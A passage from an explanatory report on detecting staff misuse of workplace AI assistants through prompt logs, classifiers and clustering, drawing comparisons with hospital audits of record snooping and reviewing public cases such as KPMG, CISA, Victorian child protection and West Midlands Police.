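4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio produces a map of topics, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio reproduced the known topics with 94% accuracy, but the test did not measure how well it detects misuse.

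The step that protects individuals also hides most misuse by employees. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. If one fraud analyst looks up a former partner 50 times, Clio still discards the group because the conversations all come from one account. An employer could use this version to learn that hundreds of staff paste client contracts into the assistant, and then change its rules or training. It could not use it to find the analyst. *CLIOPATRA* also shows that private information can still leak through the summaries.

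When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Clustering is most useful for detecting harm spread over many requests that each look innocuous. Clio exposed a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuitable for finding rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse, even when it is used this way.

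Employers could also use clustering to improve their other detectors. Anthropic used Clio to find that its classifiers often flagged harmless messages, such as requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A reviewer who closes such alerts one at a time may not notice the pattern for months.

### Reading every entry and confirming a few

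The main advance over hospital auditing is that a model can read a whole prompt log, since no hospital could afford to have people read its whole access log. The table gives rough costs for the invented firm, using the published prices above and those in *Escalate or Close*. *Escalate or Close* estimates that screening ten million short requests a day costs between $93,000 and $614,000 a year, depending on the model.

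| Method | Input | Output | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | One prompt | Matching text and its type | Almost nothing |
| Classifier | One prompt or exchange | A score for each category | $5 to $34 |
| Session review | Session, context and policy | A verdict with reasons | $7 to $125 |
| User or role baseline | Current and past activity | How unusual the activity is | Almost nothing |
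| Clustering | All conversations | Groups with descriptions | About $98 |

The classifier prices apply to texts of up to 1,000 characters, and longer prompts would cost more. Even so, a person spending ten minutes on each prompt would need more than 33,000 hours to review the firm's daily log of 200,000 prompts.

Human review now costs more than screening by models. *Escalate or Close* calculates that if reviewers examine 0.1% of harmless traffic, their work costs more than the cheaper model's screening once each review costs more than three cents. A ten-minute review by an employee costs far more than that, so it makes sense to spend more on models if this saves reviewers' time.

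For example, the firm could have a stronger model read each alert along with the employee's role, project and tickets. The firm's original detector produces nine true alerts and 2,000 false ones a day. If the stronger model keeps 90% of the true alerts and rejects 99% of the false ones, reviewers receive about eight true alerts and 20 false ones, which they can check in under five hours. These rates are invented, and reaching them would require the stronger model to recognise the original detector's mistakes. If both models mistake a network engineer's ordinary questions for hacking, reviewers will receive false alerts about that engineer every day.

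People still have to confirm the result because the log doesn't contain everything. A manager may have asked in person for the customer's payments, or the ticketing system may be a day behind. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic takes no automated action based on Clio's groups alone, partly because innocent users could end up in a suspicious group.

Confirming alerts doesn't reveal misuse that the model missed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities for AI safety, warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight by AI systems. As in hospitals, reviewers would also have to check a sample of the sessions the software cleared. The sample is more informative if most of it comes from sessions that scored just below the threshold.

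### What AI providers' threat reports show

AI companies look for misuse by their customers and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. One operation was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. In a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic counts 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work.

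These reports are the best public evidence that searching prompts can expose serious misuse, but they don't show how often it does. Anthropic doesn't say how many alerts its staff reviewed to find the 832 accounts, and it can't know how many others it missed. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools, so some cases also begin outside the logs.

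An employer can expect different results from an AI provider's. Anyone, including a professional criminal, can open an account with a provider, whereas an employer chooses its staff. Serious crime is therefore probably much rarer in an employer's log, and the same detector will have lower precision there. Minor rule-breaking may be far more common, given how many employees admit to it in surveys, so alerts about small breaches could make the few serious ones hard to find.

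Employers and AI providers also have different clues to work with. Two of the operations that Clio uncovered were networks of accounts sending similar requests, whereas an employee who snoops on a former partner normally has one account and makes a few requests. But the employer knows the employee's identity, job and open tickets, while a provider usually has to work out who is behind an account and may never succeed.

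Some staff also have good reasons to write alarming prompts all day. A bank's fraud team asks how scams work, and a security team asks about weaknesses in its own network. Such prompts are a small part of public traffic but most of the traffic from these departments, so a classifier tuned on public traffic would flag the people whose job is to prevent fraud and network attacks.

Employers shouldn't rely on the AI provider to detect misuse for them. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety analysis covered some traffic from developers' own programs but excluded certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain their data. A provider also enforces its own rules, so it may have no reason to object to something an employer prohibits, such as uploading KPMG's training manual during an exam, which broke KPMG's policy.

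### Private matters in the log

All of these methods except pattern matching work better with the full text of conversations, which can be very personal. An employee may ask the office assistant about a medical symptom, or for help with a complaint against a manager or an application for another job. False alarms can expose these details to a reviewer. Anthropic found through Clio that its classifier had wrongly flagged CVs. If an employer's classifier did the same, a reviewer who opened the alert would find no misuse but would learn that a colleague wants to leave.

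A store of everybody's prompts is also an attractive target for snooping. d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2023), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, expect malicious insiders to target the data that AI systems collect in use, because leaking it would do the most damage. Search makes snooping easier. A nurse who snoops has to open one record at a time, but anyone who can search a prompt store can type a colleague's name and read what the whole company has written about them, including human resources drafts.

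Employers can reduce these risks, usually at some cost to detection.

| Safeguard | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Keep measurements but not text | Reviewers can't judge alerts or search after a complaint |
| Replace names with fixed codes | Small, if tickets use the same codes |
| Show reviewers only flagged sessions | Misuse that raises no alert stays hidden |
| Show only groups above a minimum size | Misuse by one person disappears |
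| Delete text after a short time | Old cases and long-term patterns are lost |
| Let few people read the text, and log their reading | Small, though reviews may take longer |

The strictest option on the list is practical for some purposes. One part of PayPal's gateway computes statistics from the text of requests and answers without storing the text. These statistics are enough to measure how much each team uses a model, but a reviewer who had only them would learn nothing about the Friday-evening prompt.

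Fixed codes are a better compromise. Software replaces each name or customer number with a code, using the same code each time for the same person. If the ticketing system uses the same codes, the employer can still check whether the analyst has a ticket for customer "K7F2" without revealing the customer's identity to the reviewer. But the software has to recognise the names first, and the filter that Ogundoyin and Ikram tested missed about three in ten pieces of protected information.

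Encryption offers stronger protection. d'Aliberti and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer that even its operator can't read. An employer could run its detector in one and release only the alerts. They also discuss fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, but consider it far too slow for systems that need speed. With either method, someone eventually has to read the flagged text to confirm an alert.

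Staff also need to know what the employer records. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) includes a sample notice that appears when software finds an AI agent on an employee's computer. The notice lists the tools found, marks which ones the employer has approved, and tells the employee that IT security logs both the detection and their acceptance of the policy. The employer's lawyers and data protection officer have to check the wording before the employer uses it. The sample no longer includes a sentence that held users responsible for everything an agent does, because that sentence might misstate the law in countries such as France.

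That notice doesn't mention prompts, so an employer that stores them would have to add who can read them, why and for how long. A clear notice would probably lead some staff to ask private questions on their own phones instead. This would protect them and do the employer little harm, but people who intend misuse could also switch to their phones.

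## Investigation, sanctions and deterrence

After a reviewer judges that an alert looks like misuse, the organisation still has to prove who was responsible and decide how to respond. Most cases of snooping end at this stage without publicity, but one in Florida led to prison sentences.

### The Florida case

*Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a case at a Florida hospital group. An employee who registered emergency patients could open records from sites across the centre of the state. In 2009 he met the manager of two chiropractic clinics, who began paying him to find patients who had been in road accidents. The manager's staff then phoned these patients to offer treatment and lawyers.

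From late 2009 to July 2011, somebody using the employee's password viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients. Other people in the same job normally opened the records of 12,100. A count of patients per user would have made the account stand out, but the hospital did not monitor access this way.

In July 2011 the hospital dismissed him for a separate violation, opening the record of a doctor who had died in a shooting in one of its car parks. It did not check what other records he had opened. By contrast, California Pacific Medical Center followed up a pharmacist's first 14 violations and found 844 more patients whose records the pharmacist had improperly opened.

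The clinic manager then recruited the employee's wife, who also worked for the hospital. In August a nurse there complained that a caller had recited the details of her daughter's accident and offered a lawyer. The log showed that the wife and another employee had improperly opened the daughter's record. Both denied it, and the hospital dismissed them. The hospital did not search the log thoroughly and find the husband's activity until after the nurse's complaint.

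CMS says patient complaints are the most common way unauthorised access is discovered, citing a 2013 survey in Minnesota. About 34% of hospitals and 57% of clinics in that survey audited access in response to alerts from their record systems.

### Proving who was at the keyboard

The FBI could show fairly easily that the access was improper. Many of the patients had gone to emergency departments where the employee did not work, and hospital staff told the agent that someone in his job rarely needed such records. But staff shared passwords, and the system let one user log in at several computers at once, so his username did not prove that he was typing. The agent and the hospital therefore had to combine several kinds of evidence.

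| Evidence | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | His account viewed 763,000 patients | Who was using the account |
| Payroll records | He was clocked in when it happened, at terminals he used | Whether a colleague on the same shift did it |
| Time spent on each screen | The user was looking for accident victims | Who the user was |
| Bank records | The clinic manager sent him and his wife cheques | What the cheques were for |
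| Phone records | He called or texted the manager | What they discussed |
| Interviews with patients | Callers knew about the accidents within days | How the callers found out |

The log did not record the user's purpose, but the screen times made it fairly obvious. The user kept opening a list that showed ten patients at a time, and usually left it within a second. The screens that stayed open longer contained either an accident victim or a patient whose record the user went on to explore. At one second per screen, viewing all 763,000 patients would mean opening about 76,000 screens and would take only 21 hours.

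The hospital identified more than 12,000 accident victims whose records he had improperly opened. If he had known whom to look up and opened only those records on top of his normal work, his total would have been about twice the usual number, which a reviewer could easily have attributed to a busy job.

Prosecutors charged all three in August 2012. The employee pleaded guilty about two months later and received a year and a day in prison. The clinic manager got four years, and the wife got two years' probation.

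### Who has to act, and where cases stall

Several departments have to cooperate on a case. In NHS England's guidance for privacy staff, technical teams supply the logs, and the privacy office advises on whether the access was unlawful and whether to report it to the ICO. The privacy office may also have to ensure that affected patients are told. Line managers lead the disciplinary process with advice from human resources, and lawyers advise on crimes and on contacting the police. The manager leading the disciplinary process may therefore have little experience of reading access logs, and may also depend on the accused employee to cover shifts.

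Time is one obstacle. The National Data Guardian reported that some organisations already lack the time to check their alerts. A formal investigation takes far longer than checking an alert. In Nottingham, 19 months passed between the solicitor's letter and the announcement of the first outcomes.

Staff can also leave before the case ends. In response to a freedom of information request, East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust (2026) listed two employees who had resigned before their cases concluded. In Bristol, a doctor who had already left the trust reported themselves to the General Medical Council, according to Dean. The council can still act against doctors who have changed jobs, but receptionists and clerks have no comparable regulator, so their resignation may end the matter unless the ICO or the police take it up.

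The outside bodies largely depend on employers to refer cases. In Healthcare Management's *Trust sacks 11 staff members for inappropriate access of Nottingham victims*, the General Medical Council says it expects trusts to investigate fully and make referrals. But HSJ's *Nearly 50 staff at Liverpool trust disciplined for accessing victims’ care records* quotes a regulator, apparently the ICO, as saying the Liverpool trust had referred nobody for suspected data protection offences. NHS England's letter of July 2026 only requires employers to consider telling the ICO and the police about unlawful access.

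Most confirmed cases end in something milder than dismissal. Over five years, NHS organisations sacked more than 200 staff for snooping and sanctioned around 2,000 others, according to HSJ's *Hundreds sacked for snooping on patient records*. In 2025–26 East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust counselled 11 staff informally, gave two a final written warning and reported no dismissals. The Nottingham trust was harsher, initially dismissing 11 of the 25 staff it sanctioned over the dead victims' records, perhaps because the case was very public or because looking up murder victims' records is worse than most snooping.

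### Prosecutions and suspensions

The ICO has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in the last decade for unlawfully accessing patient records. Health organisations reported 1,445 cases of improper access to such records between 2019 and 2025 (Bennett, 2026, *Jim Mackey orders Nhs suspension for suspected snooping, 205 trusts warned*). If both rates were steady, there was fewer than one prosecution per 100 reports. The proportion of staff involved who were prosecuted is probably even lower, because one report can involve dozens of people, although the 16 prosecutions exclude any cases the police brought.

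Even an attempt to sell a famous patient's records may not reach court. According to Muncaster, the ICO gave a formal caution to a former healthcare worker who had tried to access and sell the records of the Princess of Wales. Digital Health's *NHS staff to face sack or prison for unlawful patient data access* quotes Saif Abed, a security consultant who calls enforcement "notoriously weak", doubts that warnings from leaders will achieve much, and wants audits to be mandatory.

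On 25 September 2026 NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, told all 205 trusts to immediately suspend anyone suspected of snooping on patient records and cut off their access to NHS systems. Bennett reports Mackey's reason, which was that suspects should not stay in post during an investigation that takes days or weeks. *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension* (Manga, 2026) also describes the order as part of a "zero-tolerance" crackdown.

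The number of innocent staff suspended depends on what counts as suspicion. If the Nottingham trust had suspended all 98 people who opened the dead victims' records, it would have sent home at least 50 who had done nothing wrong. Waiting for the initial fact-finding would have reduced the number of suspensions to 48, but the investigations of those 48 people took many months. If a trust suspended staff because of unreviewed alerts from its monitoring software, nearly all of those suspended would be innocent, for the base-rate reasons explained earlier.

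Suspension stops a suspect from opening more records or asking colleagues to do so. It seems reasonable once somebody has checked the rota and the patient's appointments and still can't explain the access.

### The dispute over lawful access

NHS England's first guidance for staff, published in July 2026, worried doctors because it seemed to forbid some of their ordinary work. The Association of Anaesthetists' *NHS England's updated guidance on accessing patient records* gives three examples: following up a patient's progress, quality assurance and planning for a later operation. Viggers (2026), in *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records*, warned that staff who failed to follow the guidance could be dismissed, referred to a professional regulator or even prosecuted.

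The British Medical Association asked for "important clarifications", according to Pye, and an updated version appeared in August. As it stood in September, NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* accepted many purposes besides treating the patient:

- reflective practice, such as checking how a patient fared after the doctor's own treatment
- complaints, safety investigations and legal action
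- reviews of deaths and complications
- clinical audit and teaching
- operational work, such as finding a bed or arranging an appointment

Access must also be necessary for the purpose, be limited to the information reasonably required and fit what the patient would expect. Opening the wrong record by mistake is not unlawful, but the person should stop reading once they notice the error. Staff generally may not use their work login to view their own record, or a friend's record at the friend's request.

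medConfidential argues that the new version is too wide, because snoopers can hide among honest staff. It proposes a stricter test: could the employee sit beside the patient's bed, explain the access and have the patient agree to it?

A surgeon who opens the record of someone they operated on six months ago is acting lawfully if they want to learn from the result, but not if the patient is also a neighbour and they are just curious. The log entry is the same in both cases, but an investigator can check whether the surgeon took part in the operation, which pages they read and how often they came back. Reading one discharge summary fits the lawful explanation much better than opening the patient's psychiatric letters every month.

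The revision was probably necessary, since a rule against follow-up would make it harder for doctors to learn from their mistakes. But it also gives snoopers with a past connection to the patient a plausible excuse, so reviewers are less likely to recognise misuse.

### The email-warning trial

The best evidence on how to respond to snooping is an email trial by Jiang and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in 2022. It ran at a US academic medical centre from 1 January to 31 July 2018 and covered 444 medical staff whom the monitoring system had flagged for improper access. According to the researchers, 219 of them were chosen at random. The centre emailed these staff on the night of the access to say that it had noticed and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 heard nothing until the trial ended.

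| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeats involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |
| Average violations per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

In the unwarned group, 27% of repeat violations came within ten days of the first, so a warning that took two weeks to arrive would have been too late to prevent these. Another 17% came more than 90 days after the first.

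Follow-up ended on 31 July for everyone, so it ranged from up to seven months for staff flagged in January to a few days for those flagged in late July. This affects both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but the share of unwarned staff who reoffend within a full seven months is probably higher than 40%.

Nearly all the repeats involved the same patient as the first access. The centre forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends and co-workers without prior written authorisation, and some of the 444 may have been following a relative's treatment without realising that this broke the rules. The email may have stopped them more by informing them of the rule than by threatening them. The trial provides much less evidence about people who move from one victim to another, because the unwarned group had only 13 repeats involving a different patient.

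The centre verified that all the flagged accesses were real violations, but it found repeat violations through the same monitoring system, so it would have missed a warned employee who borrowed a colleague's login. The trial compared a warning with months of no action, whereas many hospitals would have started a disciplinary process. The paper is also carelessly written. Its title wrongly calls the trial nonrandomized, and its methods section describes a statistical test of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which must be left over from another study.

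None of this seems likely to explain the difference between 2% and 40%. But the trial tested a response to snooping that the centre had already detected. All 444 staff had snooped at least once in a system that logged them, and the trial had no group without logging.

The benefit therefore depends on how much snooping the hospital detects. Suppose that 1,000 employees snoop for the first time and the software flags 100 of them. Without emails, about 400 of the 1,000 would snoop again. Emailing the 100 would reduce that number only to about 362, because the other 900 would receive no email.

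### Announced monitoring with little review

No experiment seems to have settled whether announcing monitoring deters people when the organisation rarely reviews the log. NHS England tells privacy staff that people are more likely to attempt unlawful access if they believe it is unmonitored or has no consequences. This is plausible, but the guidance gives no data.

Surveys offer some indirect evidence. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, analysed 303 questionnaires from staff at a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment was more certain, or more severe, were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy policy. The link between certainty and intention also depended on how closely staff thought the hospital monitored them.

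Employees filling in a questionnaire from their hospital have an obvious reason to say they intend to follow the rules, even if it is anonymous. The respondents came from units willing to take part, and nobody compared their answers with the access log. One of the two questions about severity asked whether the hospital disciplines people who break the rules, which sounds more like a question about certainty. Kuo and colleagues note that earlier studies of deterrence in information security had mixed results.

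Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that punishment discourages people if it is severe, certain and swift. Kuo and colleagues say that researchers rarely study swiftness, and they cite a review of many studies in which certainty mattered more than severity for white-collar offences. The email trial fits this quite well, since the message was mild but arrived the same night and made clear that the hospital had noticed.

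Real cases suggest that a general announcement is not enough to prevent misuse. One of the Nottingham trust's systems warned staff at login that their activity could be audited, but at least 25 people still opened the victims' records improperly. We don't know how many others the warning discouraged. In Florida, the employee's dismissal did not deter his wife, who joined the scheme within about a month. She may have concluded, correctly at that point, that the hospital punished people for looking up a murdered doctor but had not noticed the sale of accident records.

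According to Bennett, Mackey has warned NHS staff that anyone who looks at a record out of curiosity will be found out. Staff who know of colleagues who were never caught may not believe the warning. A hospital could test such messages by sending them to randomly chosen departments, changing the review rate in some of them, and investigating a random sample of accesses in each. Counting only the cases found by ordinary monitoring might make departments with more review appear to have more snooping.

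### Proving misuse from a prompt

In the earlier example, a fraud analyst with a genuine ticket for a customer asks the company's AI assistant where the customer usually goes on Friday evenings. The prompt is far more informative than a hospital log entry, but an investigator still has to establish who wrote it, whether a rule forbade it, why the analyst asked, and what the analyst did with the answer.

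Identifying who wrote a prompt can be as hard as it was in Florida. Matching a prompt to payroll records is less useful when people work at home at irregular hours, but the employer can check which device sent it and what else the same person was doing on that device. If the messages just before and after the prompt concern the analyst's own cases, it is less likely that a stranger wrote it on an unlocked laptop.

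The categories in NHS England's guidance apply fairly well to AI use. The hospital examples below come from the guidance, and the AI examples are invented.

| Type of act | In a hospital | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Opening the record of a patient with the same name | Attaching the wrong client's file |
| Blocked attempt | Trying to open a record that the system blocks | Asking for a colleague's salary and getting a refusal |
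| Personal use | Checking one's own test results | Asking the assistant to find one's own disciplinary file |
| Permitted access, forbidden purpose | Altering a treated patient's record to avoid scrutiny | Using a fraud ticket to learn a customer's habits |

Intent is easiest to judge from a sequence of actions. A lawyer who attaches the wrong file, notices and starts again with the right one has almost certainly made a mistake. If the lawyer asks several detailed questions about the wrong client's divorce, a mistake no longer explains what happened. The FBI made a similar inference from how many seconds the Florida employee spent on each screen.

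Some sequences of log entries are misleading. Rewording a request after a refusal may look like an attempt to get round a safeguard, but people also do it when a filter has wrongly blocked legitimate work. Alarming text may be a joke, a quotation from an email the employee received or part of a training exercise. If an AI agent chose which files to open, the employee is responsible for the request but may not have intended the search. It makes sense to ask the employee for an explanation before deciding, and to check it against tickets, colleagues' accounts and the rest of the log.

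### Could a quick notice work for AI?

An employer could copy the email trial by sending a short notice on the evening after a flagged prompt. This would probably work best for clear, minor breaches, such as pasting a file labelled confidential into an unapproved tool. The software can recognise the act reliably, the notice can name the file and the rule, and many recipients will not have known about the rule.

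Notices are less suitable for vague categories. The centre in the trial later confirmed every access it had flagged, whereas nearly all of the alerts from the invented firm's original detector are false. Employees would soon delete such notices unread. Even with the stronger second model, about 20 of the 28 daily notices would go to innocent people. The notices would have to ask for an explanation without accusing anyone, and somebody would have to read the replies.

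A notice also alerts a serious offender that the employer is watching. Someone selling customer data may delete conversations or switch to a personal phone, so the employer should preserve the evidence first and send no notice where it suspects a crime. The Florida employee was earning money from each batch of patients, and an email might only have led him to use a colleague's password.

An advantage of sending the notice in the evening, rather than showing a warning before the act, is that a notice several hours later reveals less about exactly what triggered it.

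An employer could test for itself whether notices work by sending them to a random half of the staff with confirmed minor breaches and comparing how many in each half reoffend. If 40% of the unwarned group reoffended, as in the hospital, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 20%. The employer would also have to check for use of other AI tools, because the notices would appear to have worked if warned staff had merely moved to a chatbot it doesn't log.

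## How AI misuse at work has been discovered

Six public cases, four of them Australian, give some idea of how AI misuse at work is discovered. Monitoring exposed the misuse in two of them, though one is disputed. In three others, somebody noticed mistakes in the finished work.

### Misuse that monitoring exposed

KPMG Australia began monitoring AI use in its internal tests in 2024. By February 2026 it had found 28 cases of misuse in the financial year that began in July 2025, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. In one case, a partner uploaded a training manual to answer an exam question. The firm's systems detected the upload within two months, and KPMG fined the partner.

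The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the partner had to pay the fine and retake the test. The partner also reported the breach to a professional body, which opened its own investigation. The press accounts do not explain what the monitoring tools record.

KPMG could detect misuse more easily than most employers. Staff may download the course materials during a test but may not upload them to an AI tool, and the firm presumably knows when each person is taking a test. Almost any upload in that period is suspicious, whatever the prompt contains. Misuse is therefore much more common among these uploads than in ordinary office use, as it was among the people who opened the Nottingham victims' records.

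The firm has about 10,000 staff and runs more than 20,000 tests a year. If it spreads the tests evenly over the year, 28 cases in seven and a half months is about one for every 450 tests. The true rate could be far higher, because monitoring on a work computer would not detect someone photographing a question with their own phone. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, gave up remote exams in late 2025 because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating.

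Automated internal security alerts reportedly also exposed uploads by Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, the US agency that helps defend government networks against cyberattacks. Politico first reported the uploads on 27 January 2026, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, Gottumukkala put sensitive but unclassified contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, and the department reviewed whether he had exposed government information.

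It is not clear that Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT was misuse. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, but its spokesperson told Hansen (*CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*) that he had permission for "short-term and limited" use. He reportedly last used it under this exception in mid-July, which conflicts with Politico's report of warnings as late as the first week of August.

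The department's records should be enough to settle both points, since alerts are normally timestamped and the exception presumably had written terms. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked CISA for the uploaded documents, any guidance on the scope of the permission and an unredacted copy of the review.

In late February 2026 the department moved Gottumukkala to another post. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) describes growing concern about his qualifications, while a senior official praised his work. So we can't treat the move as punishment for the uploads.

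### A court report in Victoria

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about the risks to a young child. The worker's manager approved the report, and their department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, one of the department's lawyers read the report and suspected from its odd language and poor risk assessment that it had been written with ChatGPT.

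The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the worst error. The worker's report stated that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it gave as evidence of the parents' care. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change the decisions about the child.

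The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. The department couldn't check this because its logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not what anyone typed, and it had no access to the prompt history in the worker's own account. The commissioner's office concluded that the worker had probably entered names, partly because colleagues said that, while showing them how to use the tool, the worker had typed in clients' names.

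The lawyer caught this particular report within about a week, but those colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, and possibly longer. They could have reported it, but may not have seen it as misuse. The department had no specific rules on ChatGPT at the time, although it later argued that the worker had broken its general technology policy.

The department then searched for other misuse in two ways. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled within a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, such as American spelling and overly positive descriptions of families. ChatGPT use in these 100 cases is suspected but unconfirmed. The reviewers often found it hard to tell whether ChatGPT or the unit's generally poor practice had produced a bad passage, and they sometimes disagreed.

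The department also searched its web logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited ChatGPT. The logs could not show who had misused it, so the chief information officer emailed all of these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Ten people replied, mentioning harmless uses such as translation and writing an Outlook macro.

The worker resigned, which limited how much the department could ask. The commissioner's office found that the department had itself seriously breached the state's privacy principles by having no controls aimed at tools like ChatGPT. It ordered the department to block 15 named AI tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

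The department had also started to monitor visits to AI tools and automatically remind users of its guidelines. This resembles the hospital email trial, but the reminders are much less threatening because they go to people who may have done nothing wrong.

### A football match that never happened

In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv not attend a match in Birmingham. The force's report to the city's safety advisory group, dated 23 October, mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

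The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) sets out how the force explained the error to Parliament:

| Date | Explanation by the chief constable, Craig Guildford |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | "Social media scraping", not an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | A Google search; the force does not use AI |
| 12 January 2026 | Microsoft Copilot |

Outsiders had suspected for weeks that AI had produced the match. The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* came out about a week after Guildford first appeared before the committee. Confirmation came from inside the force, during an official inspection. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), reports that one interviewee clearly stated that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

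The committee learned that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that people in the force had disclosed it internally by 6 January. Nobody had told Guildford before he gave evidence that day. As in Victoria, some colleagues knew about the AI use before the people responsible for dealing with it did.

If the search had gone through a work account with auditing switched on, the force could probably have searched its stored prompts for "West Ham" as soon as MPs asked about the match. That would have been much quicker than spending six weeks asking people what they remembered. If somebody used a personal account, the force would have had no prompts to search.

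The made-up match was the easiest error to find, because anyone can check whether a match took place. The committee reports that some of the force's false claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It is harder to tell whether an exaggerated account of real events came from an AI tool or a person. Cooke found that the force had overstated the part Maccabi fans played, and attributed this partly to confirmation bias.

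Officers' use of Copilot was still suspended in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The police watchdog, the IOPC, is investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. Its investigation concerns how the force gathered and presented information for the ban, which goes well beyond the use of Copilot.

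### Why logs miss careless use of answers

In 2025, the accounting firm Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a report to a government department. According to HRD, the $440,000 report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI and corrected the report. It is unclear whether anyone broke the firm's rules, so this may have been carelessness rather than misuse.

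In all three cases somebody relied on an AI tool's answer without checking it properly. A usage log records the question and the answer, but the failure happens afterwards, when the person copies the answer into a document and sends it on. The prompt behind the false match may have been just a question about when Maccabi last played in Britain. No sensible rule would flag that, and a reviewer would see a police employee doing ordinary research.

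The Victorian worker's prompts would have been easier to flag because they probably contained clients' names. A filter for personal data might have raised an alert before the report reached the court. But the alert would have been about data leaving the department, and a reviewer could have resolved it without noticing that the draft misjudged the risk to the child.

An employer that stores AI answers could also use software to compare important documents with them and mark the passages that match, so whoever signs off a document knows which claims to check first. In Victoria this might have helped the manager, who approved the report without noticing the contradiction about the doll. This check would work less well if staff rewrote the text, and not at all if they used a tool that the employer doesn't log.

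### The flood victims' data

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, a tool the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet held personal information, including some health information, about people who had applied for help with flood-prone homes.

The public did not learn for more than six months that a NSW government contractor had uploaded flood victims' data to ChatGPT. When the NSW Reconstruction Authority announced the breach, the estimate was that it affected up to 3,000 people, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* puts the number at 2,031, following a forensic analysis. The authority has since limited manual downloads from its core systems and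 introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools.

The authority commissioned an independent review of how it had identified and managed the breach, but the public summary covers only the improvements the review recommended, not what first revealed the upload. The published dates fit two possibilities. An alert may have gone off in March, followed by months of work to establish whose data was in the file, which would mean that monitoring succeeded but the response was slow. Or the authority may have known nothing until much later, which would mean that monitoring failed.

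The later analysis was clearly more successful than the one in Victoria. The NSW Reconstruction Authority could identify the file, count the people in it and write to them, whereas the Victorian department never established exactly what its employee had entered. But this did not recover the data, and the authority's public register lists the period of exposure as "ongoing".

### Routes of discovery

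| Case | What first revealed it | Time to discovery | What the logs contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Australia | Monitoring of internal tests | Under two months | Exposed the upload |
| CISA (disputed) | Automated warnings, reportedly | Probably immediate | Exposed the uploads |
| Victorian child protection | Odd wording in a finished report, noticed by a lawyer | About a week after filing | Showed visits to ChatGPT, but only afterwards |
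| West Midlands Police | False match in a finished report | Under six weeks for the error, 11 for the use of AI | Nothing known |
| Deloitte Australia | False quotation and references in a finished report | Not published | Nothing known |
| New South Wales flood data | Not published | Not published | Not published |

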